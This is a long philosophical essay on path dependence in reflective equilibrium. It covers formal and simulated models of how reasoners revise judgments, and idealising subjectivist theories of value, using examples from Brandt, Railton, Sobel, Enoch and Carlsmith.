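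D. W. Haslett objected that a reasoner could satisfy the constraint artificially, by holding back some judgments at the narrow stage and using them later to support the background theories. Knight replies that this misreads the constraint. A judgment that supports the principle counts at the narrow stage, and the reasoner may not use it again. DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, since someone who invented background theories to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method. DePaul's argument deals with deliberate cheating, but the man in the example may be sincere, and a rule against counting a judgment twice could help him notice his mistake.

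The constraint still allows moral beliefs to influence beliefs about the world. Cordes argues that if the evidence favours neither determinism nor its denial, a person may reasonably accept whichever fits better with her moral beliefs. She cannot then cite that view as support for those same moral beliefs.

A more serious limitation is that two different judgments can have a common source. Anna learned from her book on evolution to discount her horror at sacrificing individuals. She might also have concluded from it that the boundaries between persons matter less than people think. She could then use the first lesson to support her principle and the second to support a background theory. This would satisfy the constraint, even though both lessons came from the same author.

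### A version that a computer can run

Most descriptions of the method do not specify how much to adjust, or when to prefer a simpler principle to a better fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote rules exact enough for a computer to follow. In their model, a topic consists of a fixed list of sentences, their negations, and the valid arguments that connect them. The reasoner's commitments are the sentences she accepts, whether about particular cases or more general. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can conflict in less obvious ways. Her theory must be a fully consistent set of principles from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from them.

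Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, evaluate the combination of commitments and theory. N is the number of sentences, not counting negations.

- Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments: A = 1 − (D/N)². D increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the reasoner has not accepted.
- Systematicity rewards theories that derive much from little: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c the number of sentences in the theory's content.
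- Faithfulness measures closeness to the starting commitments: F = 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number of them that she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = α_A × A + α_S × S + α_F × F.

The process then runs as follows.

1. Holding the commitments fixed, the program compares every consistent theory and adopts the one with the highest Z.
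2. Holding that theory fixed, it compares every permitted set of commitments and adopts the one with the highest Z.
3. If several options tie for the highest score, it keeps the current one if that is among them, and otherwise picks one at random.
4. It repeats the first two steps until neither changes anything.

The process always ends, because Z never falls and there are finitely many combinations of commitments and theory. But it may stop before reaching the best combination, because each step improves either the commitments or the theory, not both. In a full equilibrium, no other combination scores higher, and the commitments are exactly the sentences that follow from the theory.

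As it stands, this is a model of narrow equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that it can represent background theories if the list includes arguments that are valid only when those theories are assumed. But the list never changes, so the program cannot introduce a new principle.

### Four sentences about trolleys

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) illustrates the model with four sentences from a reconstruction of an article by Judith Jarvis Thomson.

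- s1: The judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- s2: The bystander at the switch may divert the trolley so that one person dies instead of five.
- s3: The bystander on the bridge must not push the man into the trolley's path to save five.
- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

The reasoner starts with s1, s2 and s3. The principle s4 implies s1 and s3 but contradicts s2. Freivogel weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

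In the first step, the program looks for a theory to fit the three verdicts. A theory consisting of s4 alone contradicts one commitment and has one consequence, s4 itself, that the reasoner has not yet accepted. So D = 1.3, A = 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894, and Z = 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.942. The best theory that retains the verdict on the switch lists all three verdicts as separate principles and scores 0.909, so the program adopts s4.

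It then revises the commitments to suit s4. Keeping s2 would give 0.966, having no view about the switch 0.991, and rejecting s2 0.994. The reasoner concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley. A further round changes nothing, and Freivogel confirms that this is a full equilibrium.

The conflict could have ended in other ways.

| Resolution | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
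|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept s4 and reverse the verdict on the switch | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.994 |
| Accept s4 and suspend judgment on the switch | 0.99 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.991 |
| Keep only the verdict on the judge, as both commitment and theory | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| Keep all three verdicts as separate principles and reject s4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |

The bottom row is the position many people would want to hold, at least until they find a better principle. It scores lower because three principles that imply little beyond themselves are unsystematic. Keeping all three verdicts scores higher than the top row only if 0.0625 × α_F is greater than 0.25 × α_S, so faithfulness must have more than four times the weight of systematicity. Someone who cares that much about her original judgments can follow the same rules and keep her verdict about the switch.

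The third row shows a weakness in the measure of systematicity. A "theory" consisting of one verdict about one judge counts as perfectly systematic, and the reasoner scores well by having no opinion about anything else. A later technical report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024), examines such trivial outcomes and tests alternatives to the measure.

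The verdict on the switch was also easier to shift in the order experiments, so giving it up is not unreasonable. But the program had no information about that. It treats all commitments as equally firm, and would have reversed s2 even if the reasoner had been surer of it than of anything else. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. A reasoner with pen and paper can add them herself. She can also look for a fifth sentence that distinguishes diverting a threat from creating one, which the program can't do.

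### How often the results agree

To test whether the method leads people to the same position, Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences without content. He ran each set from two random starting positions. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. Freivogel leaves the others out of his comparisons because he thinks a reasoner who could still improve her position is not yet justified in it.

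In 10,440 of the 13,621 runs, or 77 per cent, only one full equilibrium was possible. In the other 23 per cent, the same starting position, arguments and weights could lead to more than one, which is path dependence as defined earlier. In the model, this happens only when several options have equal scores and the program picks one at random. The order in which the program finds conflicts doesn't matter, because it compares all the options at every step.

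Beisbart and colleagues give an example of such a fork. A reasoner accepts five unconnected sentences, s3 to s7. One possible principle implies s3, s4 and s5 but contradicts s6, while a rival implies s5, s6 and s7 but contradicts s4. The two options are symmetrical, so the program chooses between them at random. In the reported run, it picks the rival, together with s3 as an extra principle. On the next round it drops s3 from the theory, which is simpler without it, and then from the commitments as well. The reasoner ends up accepting s6 and rejecting s4. If the program had picked the first principle instead, she would have accepted s4 and rejected s6, with an equally good score.

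Agreement was less common when the starting positions differed. In 2,444 pairs, each reasoner reached exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these (27 per cent) both reached the same one. Freivogel considers this respectable for random starting points. He also used weaker tests of convergence. One was whether the two positions were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Some of that rise came from reasoners removing contradictions within their own positions, because a position that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other. The average similarity of the positions rose from 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical.

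The remaining 69 per cent of pairs, which are incompatible, matter more for reliability. If the sentences had truth values, at least one position in each of these pairs would contain a falsehood. At most about 65 per cent of the end positions, counted pair by pair, could then be wholly true, by the same reasoning as for the earlier ceiling on accuracy.

Freivogel also tested the accusation that the method can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 possible starting positions. A median of 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, and these led to a median of 22 different end positions, so there are far fewer equilibria than starting points. But in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in some end position and its negation in another. Critics are therefore right about the model when they say that the method could justify any individual moral claim, given a suitable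 starting point. Freivogel answers that people who discover such differences should reopen their equilibria. His simulated reasoners cannot do this because they never meet.

The results vary with the weights.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | One start, one result | Two starts, same result | Compatible pairs, start → end | Median number of end positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
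| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% → 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% → 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

The simulated reasoners generally agree more when systematicity has more weight, and Freivogel suspects that systematicity explains most of the convergence. He regards that as good news for the method, and it does answer critics who say that equilibrium merely makes one's prejudices consistent. But the convergence is weak evidence of truth, because the reasoners agree partly because they all prefer theories with few principles, and this preference would mislead them all if the moral truth were complicated.

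The percentages do not apply to people. Freivogel notes that a realistic application might involve more than a hundred sentences, and so more than 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions, with many more chances for ties. Freivogel and Cacean compared four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depended heavily on details such as the number of sentences and the weights. They decline to draw a general conclusion about how well it performs.

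### Meeting cases one at a time

Philosophers usually meet a case, react to it, and adjust something before they meet another, and no human reasoner compares every possible theory at every step. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model reasoners who work case by case. Their example is someone who believes in maximising average well-being and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. She finds the conclusion intuitively false. She can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change her principle, or keep the principle but become more or less strict about which cases it covers.

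In the simulation, each case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a model case and a tolerance, which is how far another case may differ from the model and still be acceptable. Some cases come with an intuition that the reasoner should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the reasoner uses one of the four responses, usually her favourite. A postponed case loses its intuition when she returns to it, which guarantees that she eventually reaches an equilibrium. She never reopens a decided case, and later changes to her rule must respect all her earlier verdicts.

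A smaller example with four features shows how two reasoners can diverge. Both start with the model case YYYN and accept cases that differ from it in at most one feature. They then consider NYYY, which differs in two features, but both find it intuitively acceptable. Each makes the smallest change to the model case that will accommodate NYYY. One changes it to YYYY and the other to NYYN, and the rules allow either change. Next they consider YYNY, about which neither has an intuition. The first reasoner accepts it because it differs from YYYY in one feature, and the second rejects it because it differs from NYYN in three. Each verdict then constrains everything that reasoner does later.

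Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten reasoners who did not communicate and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. Groups whose members began with different rules reached close to ten on average. Groups that began with the same rule reached fewer, but they diverged as the number of intuitions grew, because each intuition can create a conflict that requires a choice. Reasoners who mostly adjusted their tolerance converged more than those who mostly changed the model case, but some of them became so strict that they accepted no cases.

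Groups often reached a single equilibrium, or only a few, when their members had the same starting rule, favourite response, ranking of features by importance, number of intuitions, and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter find it implausible that real people would share so much. They also made the intuitions systematic, so that members found a case intuitively acceptable only if it had a certain feature. This helped groups converge only when members had intuitions about at most roughly one case in ten.

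These results are much gloomier than Freivogel's. One reason is that Baumgaertner and Lassiter mostly count exact agreement, though they also found that most of the final rules did not overlap substantially. Another is that their simulated reasoners cannot undo an early decision. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications favour success, so real people should do no better. That seems right about whether each person reaches an equilibrium but doubtful about whether people reach the same one, because someone who can reopen her early verdicts has a chance to remove the effects of an accidental choice.

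Two studies in the *Synthese* collection model slightly more realistic reasoners. In a sequel by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, the members of a group tell each other how they have classified cases and treat these verdicts as precedents. A group with more connections is more likely to converge on one principle, but that principle may be wrong, because members can also adopt each other's mistakes. Richard Lohse adapted the model of Beisbart and colleagues to reasoners who adjust their views piece by piece. He asked when citizens with different moral doctrines would come to share a conception of justice, as Rawls hoped they might. They did so more often when more of the doctrines implied that conception from the start.

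### Finding where two reasoners parted

Philosophers raised the problem of path dependence before anyone simulated it. Drawing on formal theories of belief revision, Daniel Bonevac argued in 2004 that the result of bringing judgments and principles into agreement can depend on the order in which a person deals with conflicts.

Suppose a woman is very sure that a judge must not frame an innocent person, fairly sure that one should always save the greater number, and less sure that a doctor may give a scarce drug to her own patient when it could save five strangers. The belief about numbers conflicts with both of the others, and whenever two of her beliefs conflict, she gives up the one she is less sure of. If she considers the judge first, she drops the belief about numbers and can keep her belief about the doctor, since no remaining belief conflicts with it. If she considers the doctor first,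 she drops her belief about the doctor and then, when she considers the judge, drops the belief about numbers too, so she has given up her belief about the doctor because of a principle she no longer holds.

She can correct this kind of path dependence by recording why she gave up each judgment and restoring it if that reason no longer applies. The model of Beisbart and colleagues similarly allows a judgment dropped early to return, because it measures faithfulness against the original commitments at every step. Keeping a record works only if her standards have stayed the same, however. Anna could put her horror at sacrificing individuals back on the list, but she would still discount it because her standards have changed.

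Tristram McPherson (2015) worries that if the method permits several adjustments equally, its outcome looks arbitrary, and it is hard to see how the method can determine what anyone should believe. He would be less worried if the possible outcomes were similar theories. But in Beisbart and colleagues' example of the tied principles, the two outcomes contradict each other.

T. M. Scanlon advises two people who have reached different equilibria to find where their reasoning diverged. They may have started from different considered judgments, revised them differently later, or considered different principles. At each point, they should ask whether they made the better decision or would now change it. If they are content with both routes, Scanlon thinks they should conclude that both views are justified, which he regards as pluralism, not relativism.

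The advice works best when the fork turns out to be a mistake or a random choice. A person who discovers that she chose between two principles at random learns that she has no better reason for her view than for the alternative. The advice is less helpful to Anna and Ben. They can easily find the fork, which is the choice of which book to read first, but each will judge the other's route by standards that their own route produced.

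In the same collection, Folke Tersman proposes dealing with disagreement earlier. If someone whom Anna regards as equally competent rejects one of her judgments, she should stop treating it as a considered judgment and leave it out of the process. People would then be less likely to reach radically different equilibria. Tersman admits that when fewer judgments remain, more theories will fit them and the method will leave more choices open. Anna and Ben would have to leave out most of the judgments that bear on their question.

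Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, answer that these problems are not peculiar to reflective equilibrium. Physicists have several rival accounts of quantum mechanics, each better than the others in some respects, and nobody expects a new theory of justification to settle which one to accept. People with limited time must also decide which problem to tackle first, whatever method they use. This is a fair defence against the claim that some other account of justification would do better, but it only compares reflective equilibrium with other methods, so it gives no reason to think that a person's own equilibrium is correct.

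### Whether the method is empty

Joseph Raz complained that reflective equilibrium is not a method, because it takes us back to the usual arguments about the merits of various theories and ways of arguing. McPherson similarly objects that it absorbs disputes about method instead of settling them. Tersman's way of accommodating Singer's evolutionary argument is an example of this absorption.

Scanlon concedes most of this, insisting only that the method rules out treating some class of judgments as justified in advance and excluding some class of considered judgments from the start. In the *Synthese* collection, Michael W. Schmidt offers a minimal definition with slightly more content. On his definition, a reasoner should start with her current beliefs and the theories she thinks relevant, be prepared to revise any belief, consider the system as broadly and holistically as she can, and accept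 the most plausible system given her limits. Anna and Ben have both done this but disagree about which system is most plausible, and the definition contains no further instructions.

Beisbart and Brun agree that an account of justification must exclude something, and they think the remedy is to make the method more specific. But they let background theories determine which intuitions are credible. The 2021 model is more specific still, and Beisbart and colleagues had to choose numbers for the weights to get definite results. They consider making the weights part of the method itself, varying them by topic, or letting each reasoner set her own. They acknowledge that the last policy would make the method seem arbitrary.

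The charge of emptiness is therefore related to the problem of path dependence. Where the method gives no instruction, two careful people can proceed differently without either making a mistake. Each added instruction removes some of these choices, but someone then has to defend it. A rule that gives faithfulness a weight of 0.10 settles the matter of the switch, but it is hard to see what could justify that number to a person who would rather keep her verdict. At present, defenders can at most check which conclusions hold across a wide range of reasonable weights, a test that is useful even to someone who never runs the program.

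### Coherence and truth

The coherence of a reasoner's judgments and principles does not by itself show that they are true, because incompatible positions can be equally coherent. For example, in each of the 30 sets of arguments in Freivogel's simulations, for every sentence in the list, one position in full equilibrium contained it and another contained its negation. Both positions were consistent and fully systematised, but at least one of them was wrong about that sentence.

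Beisbart and Brun accept this. Following Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler, they hold that coherence can increase credibility that judgments already have but cannot create it from nothing. A little arithmetic makes the point. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand, and two judgments that bear on it, each of which independently has a probability r of being right. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

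r² / (r² + (1 − r)²).

Agreement raises the probability to 0.69 when r = 0.6, leaves it at 0.5 when r = 0.5, and lowers it to 0.31 when r = 0.4. If judgments are worse than chance, their agreement is therefore evidence against what they agree on.

The reliability of reflective equilibrium therefore depends on whether some of the judgments are credible to begin with. Beisbart and Brun think that a normal person's sense of which judgments deserve belief is reasonably accurate, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to assume this. They may be right, but the assumption is easier to accept about memory or eyesight than about moral intuition, which nobody has calibrated. They also argue that reflective equilibrium aims to understand a subject through a theory, and that simplicity and breadth matter for this as well as truth. But someone who asks whether a government may ruin a few people to benefit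 millions probably still wants a true answer.

The formula also requires the judgments to be independent, and the search for equilibrium removes that independence. Once the reasoner in the trolley example has reversed her verdict on the switch to suit her principle, that verdict no longer counts as evidence for the principle. Her verdicts on the judge and the bridge still can, because she held them before she considered the principle. She should therefore write down her verdicts before she looks for a theory, then test the theory on cases that she judged beforehand but did not use to construct it.

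## Asking what a better-informed self would value

A reasoner who looks for reflective equilibrium works with the judgments she already has. She could instead ask what she would judge or want if she were in a better position to decide. People do this informally when they put off a decision until they have slept. Philosophers have built theories on this idea, some about what is morally right and some about what is good for a particular person. Idealising subjectivists hold that the improved self's attitudes make things valuable for the actual person, so what is valuable for her depends heavily on what counts as an improvement.

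### Recipes for a better self

Suppose Dora, a nurse of thirty, wants to leave her job and enter a convent.

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly at once, has no personal interests or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. An ideal observer could judge whether Dora may leave her elderly parents, and Dora's own wishes would have no special authority. Richard Brandt soon objected that two ideal observers might disagree, since normal people differ a good deal. The act would then be neither right nor wrong on Firth's definition.

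Brandt's own 1979 procedure, "cognitive psychotherapy", starts from the individual. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind whatever information could affect her desires, drawing on the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. A desire is rational if it survives this process, and nobody has to tell her what is worth wanting. For example, Dora may want to be a nun because a teacher she adored at the age of eight was one. Her wish is irrational if it fades as she keeps reminding herself of this, and rational if it persists.

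Brandt counted a desire as irrational only if the therapy would weaken it. Adrian Piper objects, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that "would" still refers to an imaginary therapy. This objection seems too quick, because we can often say what would happen to a glass if someone dropped it. But we know much less about desires, and nobody has been through all of Brandt's therapy.

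Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. This makes the informed self an adviser to the actual person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains the need for an adviser through the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves difficult theorems. That love has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Railton also based an account of moral rightness on this account of a person's good, as Loeb (1995) points out, so any problem with the adviser affects moral questions as well as personal ones such as career choices.

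One difficulty is that an adviser may want odd things for other people. If Dora's informed self wants leisure for herself and hard labour for Dora, we should conclude that the informed self is unkind, not that hard labour is good for Dora. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would help, but Shemmer rejects this requirement as circular, because being benevolent means aiming at someone's well-being, which the theory was meant to define.

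David Lewis proposed in 1989 that, roughly, something is a value if people would want to desire it once they had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Dora would have to imagine getting up for prayers before dawn in February, and doing so for forty years. According to Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Lewis requires her to imagine accurately but not to know every fact. Bernard Williams required even less, mainly that she have no relevant false beliefs. In his example, a man wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol.

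In Michael Smith's account (1994), a fully rational self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. For Smith, deliberating correctly includes asking whether one's desires fit into a systematically justifiable whole, and adding or dropping desires to make them fit. His account therefore includes something like a search for reflective equilibrium, and it leaves the same choices open. Smith expected fully rational people to converge in what they want, and he accepted that if they would not, there are no reasons for action of the kind we ordinarily talk about.

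Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, applied the idea to humanity as a whole in 2004. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wished to be. He proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI, which would act on these wishes wherever they coincided. Gwern Branwen notes in *Against utilitarianism* that objections to Brandt and Railton may also apply to this proposal.

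### Why the facts do not fix one result

Nearly all these procedures add information, but Velleman argues against Brandt that no amount of information is enough to settle what a person would value, because she has to represent the facts in some form and different forms move her differently. Dora might learn about the convent's infirmary from a table of staffing figures, a photograph or an old nun's diary. All three could be accurate, yet only the diary might make her want to go. Preferring the most vivid version does not solve the problem. Allan Gibbard observed that someone who vividly pictured his companions' digestive systems at work might lose all desire to dine with them, but that would not show that dining with friends is a mistake.

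Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher attracted to idealising subjectivism, points out in a 2021 essay on the view that a person may also reach very different values depending on which facts, novels and experiences come first, even if she eventually gets through them all. Anna and Ben might therefore still disagree even if both learned everything else there is to know.

Subjectivists have a further reason to expect little from information. Most of them agree with Hume that people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. Dora may be torn between a life of prayer and a life of nursing, although she knows both fairly well. She could learn that one of them is not what she thinks, which would end the conflict. But if she is right about both, it is hard to see how she could learn which to prefer from a complete knowledge of chemistry and history.

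Shemmer describes a case in which the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Suppose this happens to Dora's adviser, while Dora is an unbeliever who likes the convent for its quiet. The adviser now wants Dora to believe, but Dora has no good reason to. Shemmer suggests that the adviser may recommend only what the adviser could justify, at least in principle, to someone Dora reasonably trusts. This would exclude the conversion and make the theory more definite, but he goes on to argue that the restricted theory no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by a person's well-being.

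### One adviser and many lives

To advise Dora well, her informed self has to know what it would be like to live as a nun, go on nursing, marry or emigrate. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) considers how one person could acquire that knowledge.

If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, each life changes how she experiences the next. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had several possible first kisses can't find out what another would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone. Similarly, an adviser who spends forty years as a nun and then tries marriage learns what marriage is like for a former nun. She also has to live the lives in some order, and even ten lives have 3,628,800 possible orders.

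The obvious remedy is to let her forget each life before she begins the next, so that she comes to each one without experience of the others, and to restore all the memories at the end. She must then compare the lives. If she thought the convent best when she was a nun and the operating theatre best when she was a surgeon, someone has to decide how to combine those judgments. If she makes a fresh judgment when the memories return, it may depend on what sort of person she is at that moment, which the procedure doesn't specify.

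Rosati (1995) traces the same problem to personality in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. People who choose between a secular and a religious life, or between developing their intellect and developing their empathy, are partly choosing which tastes and sensibilities to have. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which doesn't change one's tastes. To appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful obtuseness, an adviser would have to become a different person for each. Rosati thinks someone who could do this would have no settled personality on which to base a preference for either life.

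Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the argument applies to theories that require full information, not to those that require all the information a person is capable of having. Branwen surveys other defenders, who propose comparing lives two at a time or deny that one has to live a life to judge it. Branwen's own reply is that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, and that no moral system could meet that demand.

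This is a convincing defence of ordinary advice. Dora can learn a lot from a woman who left the convent after ten years, even if later events have coloured that woman's memories. It is a weaker defence of a theory on which the adviser's verdict makes something good. If the verdict itself makes the convent good for Dora, there is no further fact for the adviser to be wrong about. A theorist who thinks the adviser can err has to say what would make her verdict wrong, and the natural way to do so is to describe a better adviser.

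### Why should a subjectivist idealise at all?

In a 2005 article, "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asked why subjectivists, who say that desires make things valuable, insist on improving the desires first. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm, since whatever the hands showed would be correct.

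Enoch suspects that subjectivists appeal to the desires of a better-informed self to avoid embarrassing results. If actual desires determined what is good for people, drinking petrol would be good for a man who wants to drink it because he thinks it is gin. Idealising his desires removes such cases, but subjectivists also need a reason to idealise that doesn't depend on already knowing which answers are right. Enoch considers several reasons and finds none adequate. One is that people already try to imagine an option fully before trusting their desire for it, but he thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value to discover. He allows that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary concept of value is in a better position.

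Sobel offers a reason for idealising that he thinks Enoch overlooked, which is that an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the experimenter gives her water between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the same flavour for everyone. These precautions make sure that she reacts to the flavours as they are, and the experimenter needs no opinion about which one she ought to prefer. According to Sobel, idealisation does the same for preferences about lives. A woman who wants to marry her school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she imagines it rather than as it would be.

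Enoch also claims that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default, since subjectivism appeals because it holds that a person's good is not alien to her. Sobel answers that nobody finds it alienating to ask the locals which restaurant is good. He is right about this, and his main point is also right as far as it goes. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

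Sobel's defence has two limits that matter for path dependence. First, he says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot perfectly forecast what the options would be like, and his own argument about first kisses is among the best reasons to think that none can. Second, the ice cream test works because the effect of toothpaste wears off and the taster's underlying palate is stable, so the experimenter can treat the effect of order as a disturbance. When someone tries out ways of life, the effect that carries over from one to the next is a change in her tastes themselves. Sobel's defence therefore justifies correcting Dora's picture of the convent, but it gives no reason to prefer the tastes she would acquire by one route to those she would acquire by another.

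### Who chooses the recipe?

If different recipes, or different orders within one recipe, yield different values, someone has to pick. Carlsmith considers three ways of doing so.

The choice of procedure might not depend on anything the person thinks. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who has all the facts has nothing more to learn about the world. But the facts would not resolve her conflicts, and a being who had all of them would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. The best explanation this being can give of their appeal is that it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, and he does not know whether his improved self has seen something precious or gone mad. Nobody deciding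 whether to put down an old dog asks what the dog would want if it were omniscient, and it is not obvious why the question would suit people any better.

Adding requirements such as empathy or calm makes the improved self more familiar, but each requirement needs a defence. For example, we would have to explain why calm judgments should count for more than passionate ones. One suggestion is to use whatever standards of reasoning work in physics or mathematics, where we can check the answers. Carlsmith asks why standards that are good for finding independent truths should govern a subject that, according to subjectivists, has none.

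The person could instead use the recipe she now favours. If Dora trusts long silent retreats more than argument, her improved self would go on retreats. This suits the spirit of subjectivism but has three problems. First, Dora may be as torn about recipes as she is about the convent. Second, her preferences about recipes would overrule all her other preferences, even though they are preferences too. People do reject a way of reasoning when they see that it would make them give up something they cherish. Third, she could never be wrong about the recipe, which is hard to believe of someone who would like to make all her present opinions permanent before learning anything else.

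That suggests a third answer, which is to use the recipe she would favour if she were idealised. But idealising her already requires a recipe. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting rule is whichever one would win under the best voting rule. There is also no obvious point at which to stop idealising her. If ten copies of Dora think for a thousand years and check one another's steps, a hundred copies could check their work for a million years, and some step would be left unchecked wherever the process stopped.

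### A novel that makes people selfish

Carlsmith's most useful case involves an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Should her idealised self have read it?

If the procedure requires full information, it presumably includes the book, since the book and the experience of reading it are among the things to know about. The result may still depend on whether she reads it before or after a year of working in a hospice. If her present attitudes decide what to include, she will probably leave the book out, but that would protect her altruism from something that might show her a better way to live. Another person could use the same policy to avoid every book that might cure him of a prejudice.

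If her idealised attitudes decide whether she should read the novel, either choice passes. Suppose reading it would lead to a life with 9 units of benefit for her and 2 for everyone else, and not reading it would lead to 5 for her and 8 for everyone else. If she reads it, she would become an egoist who counts only her own benefit, and she would be glad she read it because 9 is more than 5. If she doesn't read it, she would be an altruist who counts the total, and she would be glad she didn't because 13 is more than 11.

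The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general, and it explains why self-endorsement is easy to obtain. Someone who comes to want a thing usually does more to bring it about than she otherwise would have. By her new values, then, whatever made her want it was a good influence, almost regardless of what the thing is or how she came to want it. Even people who were successfully brainwashed could be grateful for it. An exception would be a cult that hypnotises its recruits into prizing independent thought, since they might be appalled to learn how they came to prize it. But the test of self-endorsement rules out too few procedures to identify the right one.

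Carlsmith looks for a better test by asking whether the method of persuasion would have worked with any content. A hypnotist who could have instilled the opposite view just as easily deserves little trust. The novel passes because it persuades through its content. But people come to love their home town by a process that would have attached them to almost any other town, and few of them regard that love as a delusion. So the test is worth applying to a persuader, but it cannot settle the altruist's question.

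### Convergence, shared verdicts and small steps

A subjectivist can hope that these differences disappear because every sensible idealisation procedure, taken far enough, leads to much the same values. Nobody has ruled this out, and it may well be true on some questions. The simulations of reflective equilibrium are not encouraging, although they model much simpler reasoners. Carlsmith, when asked to guess, expected the results to depend a fair amount on where a person starts. He also raises a more troubling possibility, that everyone who learns enough ends up captured by the same idea, whatever precautions they take. The procedures would then all converge, and an idealising subjectivist could not say that they had gone wrong.

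One can argue for acting as if convergence will occur. If it does, someone who ignores her idealised self misses the right answer. If it does not, one answer is as good as another, so she loses nothing by deferring. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this last claim holds only for a person with no firm convictions. An altruist who defers to a procedure and ends up an egoist has lost something she cared about, even if no answer was uniquely correct.

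A more modest reply is to accept that there are many idealised selves and rely on what most of them share. The word "bald" is vague, but some people are definitely bald. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call those pursuits mistakes without knowing which self is the real authority. This approach is sensible and probably covers much of everyday morality, but it doesn't settle questions on which the selves disagree.

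This approach also requires a list of which selves to count. In a 2022 article, Horne (not the Zachary Horne who criticised the order experiments) describes an environmentalist whose ideally coherent selves include a marine biologist, a green investment banker and an eco-terrorist who blows up power stations. If the terrorist counts, the selves do not even agree that blowing up power stations is wrong. The usual reason for excluding her is that her values are bad. Requiring only a large majority to agree reduces the influence of a few eccentrics, but the result then depends on how many selves of each kind there are, and no procedure specifies that.

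Another proposal is to improve in small steps. Paul Christiano, replying to Carlsmith, suggested that a person might begin with changes that are easy to approve, such as removing the threat of disaster or violent conflict, and then decide on the next change from that better position. Each change then has the approval of someone who has not yet undergone it. This is an advantage over self-endorsement, since the brainwasher's victim approves only afterwards.

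But approval at each step does not guarantee that the person at the start would approve of the end. If the altruist reads the novel a chapter at a time, she might care slightly less about strangers after the first chapter, see no harm in reading the second, and by the twentieth be an egoist her original self would have refused to become. Small risks also accumulate. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed mistake, the chance of at least one in a hundred steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Christiano himself thinks the proposal loses most of its value after the first few steps, when the obvious problems are gone and the remaining question is which kind of improvement is best.

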